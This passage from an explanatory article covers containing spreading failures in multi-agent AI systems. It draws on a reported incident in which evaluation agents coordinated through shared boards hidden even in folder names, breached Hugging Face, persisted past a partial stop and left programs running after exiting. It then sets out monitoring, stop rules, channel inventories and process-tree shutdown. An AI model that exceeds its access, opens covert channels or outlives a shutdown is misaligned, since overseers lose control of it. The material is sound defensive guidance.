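The workers also lacked a good way to fail. The 898 ExploitGym tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. The agents had very large budgets and rarely gave up, so they kept searching for other ways to succeed instead of failing early as Armstrong recommended.

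These evaluations also lacked supervision. OpenAI already had monitors that read models' reasoning, but it did not run them here. The staff who handled the alerts had no clear rule for when to stop a run. OpenAI connected its agents to the attack on July 20, four days after Hugging Face disclosed it.

| Missing in July | OpenAI's change |
|---|---|
| Separation between users of the package service | Removed the service from this research environment |
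| Strong sandboxes for risky code | Requires virtual machines |
| A network barrier that does not depend on one service | Two independent layers, at the sandbox and around the cluster |
| Monitoring of reasoning | Required for training and evaluations with tools, for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol |
| A rule for stopping | Responders to the most severe alerts should pause the work unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false |
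| A way to stop all related runs | Tools in development to halt work by task, agent or type |

According to OpenAI, its current monitors would have raised an alarm more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. OpenAI had studied this incident to improve them, so the claim is weaker evidence that they would detect a different kind of failure. The changes required substantial engineering effort and delayed research. OpenAI is also training its models to stop or ask for help when a task is impossible.

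### Separate pools and cut-offs

The simplest way to keep failures from spreading through a shared resource is to divide it. If the support assistant has 60 model calls a minute, the builder can reserve 15 for the mail workers and leave 45 for the code workers. A looping code worker then delays other repairs, but customers still get replies. The drawback is that reserved calls go unused at night, when little mail arrives, while the code workers are still limited to 45 a minute.

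Processes have to be separated at the level where the provider enforces the limit. Two access keys on one account may still share a single limit. Similarly, two workers with separate logins can still exchange messages through a storage service if both can read and write the same folder.

A circuit breaker stops calls to a component that keeps failing. For example, after five failures in a row, the harness could wait a minute and then make a single test call. Without a circuit breaker, retries make an overload worse. If 20 workers each call an overloaded service and then retry three times, it receives 80 calls instead of 20. A circuit breaker also delays some calls that would have succeeded, but chance failures should rarely trigger it. If 10% of calls fail independently, the chance that any given five in a row all fail is 0.001%.

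Xie and colleagues apply the same idea to claims. Their system checks each message between agents and returns it to the sender if it contradicts confirmed facts. After a fixed number of attempts, it removes claims that are still contradicted and forwards unresolved ones with a warning. The warning may have as little effect as those in Dip and colleagues' tests. A silent failure triggers neither kind of cut-off unless a check detects it first.

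### Checks between agents and single-use workers

Xie and colleagues' full system splits every message into single claims and compares them with a record of confirmed ones. It can then verify every uncertain claim, only those from central agents, or none. In their tests, it prevented the final infection in at least 89% of runs. Each verification requires more searching and another model call, so checking only central agents' claims is a sensible compromise. In the support assistant, the central agents would include any model whose summary several workers read.

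Ordinary code can sometimes do the job with fewer resources. The builder could require the mail worker to support each statement in a bug report with a quotation from the customer's e-mail, and the checker would confirm that the quoted words appear there. The mail worker could not quote "since Tuesday's update", because the customer never wrote it. It could still attach an unrelated quotation, though, and the quotations would expose the code worker to more of the customer's untrusted text.

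A single-use worker handles one task and then exits, discarding its context. The support assistant already works this way, so a mistaken conclusion about one customer's bug doesn't carry over to later repairs. However, every worker has to rediscover the same facts about the repository. A shared notes file would save this effort but would also let errors spread between workers again, as in the calculation above.

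Single-use workers don't stop failures from spreading if their messages remain after they exit. In the July incident, a container reset returned an agent to an earlier state, but everything it had written on the board remained. Agents with small budgets also left their notes for agents that could run longer.

### An inventory of shared services

To find undeclared channels, the builder can list every service that more than one worker can reach, and what can write to and read from each one. The list has to include names, caches and settings as well as files. The messages on OpenAI's second board, for example, were in folder names.

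In the support assistant, workers can add events to the session log but cannot read it. The log still becomes a channel between workers when the supervisor uses old events to build a new worker's context. The repository can be a less obvious channel. If each sandbox receives a copy with all branches, a code worker can read whatever earlier workers stored on theirs. Copying only the main branch closes this channel. The inventory of channels should also cover files that trusted software runs later, such as build scripts.

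A builder can test the list of shared channels by replacing two workers with short programs. One writes a random string everywhere it can, and the other searches for that string everywhere it can read. This finds stored messages but not signals sent through timing or load. The test has to be rerun after every change to the system, which is the main burden of keeping the list.

Removing write access altogether is safer than blocking the particular method workers have used so far. OpenAI's first repair blocked a known route to administrator rights, and the agents had a new board two days after the rebuilt service came online. The builder can preinstall packages in the sandbox image or give each sandbox its own read-only copy. Someone then has to update the copies, and a worker that needs an unusual package can't simply install it.

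### Stopping a whole tree of processes

Stopping the worker that triggered the alarm is not enough to stop a spreading failure. On Unix-like systems, programs started by a process normally keep running after it is killed. Linux can put a worker and everything it starts into one group and kill the whole group, and deleting a container or virtual machine has a similar effect. None of these methods stops a job that the worker has started on another computer, such as an automatic build.

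The order also matters, because a supervisor may restart its workers as fast as someone kills them. A full stop of the support assistant could work like this:

1. The mail gateway stops handing out e-mails, and the build server accepts no new jobs from the assistant's branches.
2. The gateways and the connection to the model refuse every worker, so anything that survives can't send messages or spend money.
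3. The top supervisor shuts down the supervisors below it, and the operating system kills each worker's group and deletes the sandboxes.
4. A program outside the system confirms that no process is left and that no messages are still arriving.

The July incident continued after a partial stop. Early on July 12, many of the agents stopped at the same moment, including all eleven that METR's analysis ranked as the most important coordinators. METR doesn't know why. Activity fell sharply, but some of the remaining agents continued until Hugging Face locked them out the next day. Some agents had also set up programs that sent information to the board after the agents had finished.

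Even a deliberate stop took OpenAI a long time. It began to halt ExploitGym runs on July 19 and had blocked new ones by the next day. By July 23, staff had reported that all work with the main model's family had been shut down, but on July 29 they found one more version still in use and stopped it.

A full stop also interrupts healthy work. If it discards 30 repairs in the support assistant at $0.50 each, the direct cost is $15, and some customers wait longer. If an uncontained failure would cost the company $5,000, stopping makes sense once the chance of one exceeds 0.3%. An employee on call should therefore be allowed to stop the assistant without asking anyone.

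The builder needs to test the stop procedure before relying on it. For example, a worker can start a second program, which starts a third, and each sends a signal to an outside server every second. Any signal that arrives after the stop comes from a process that the procedure missed.
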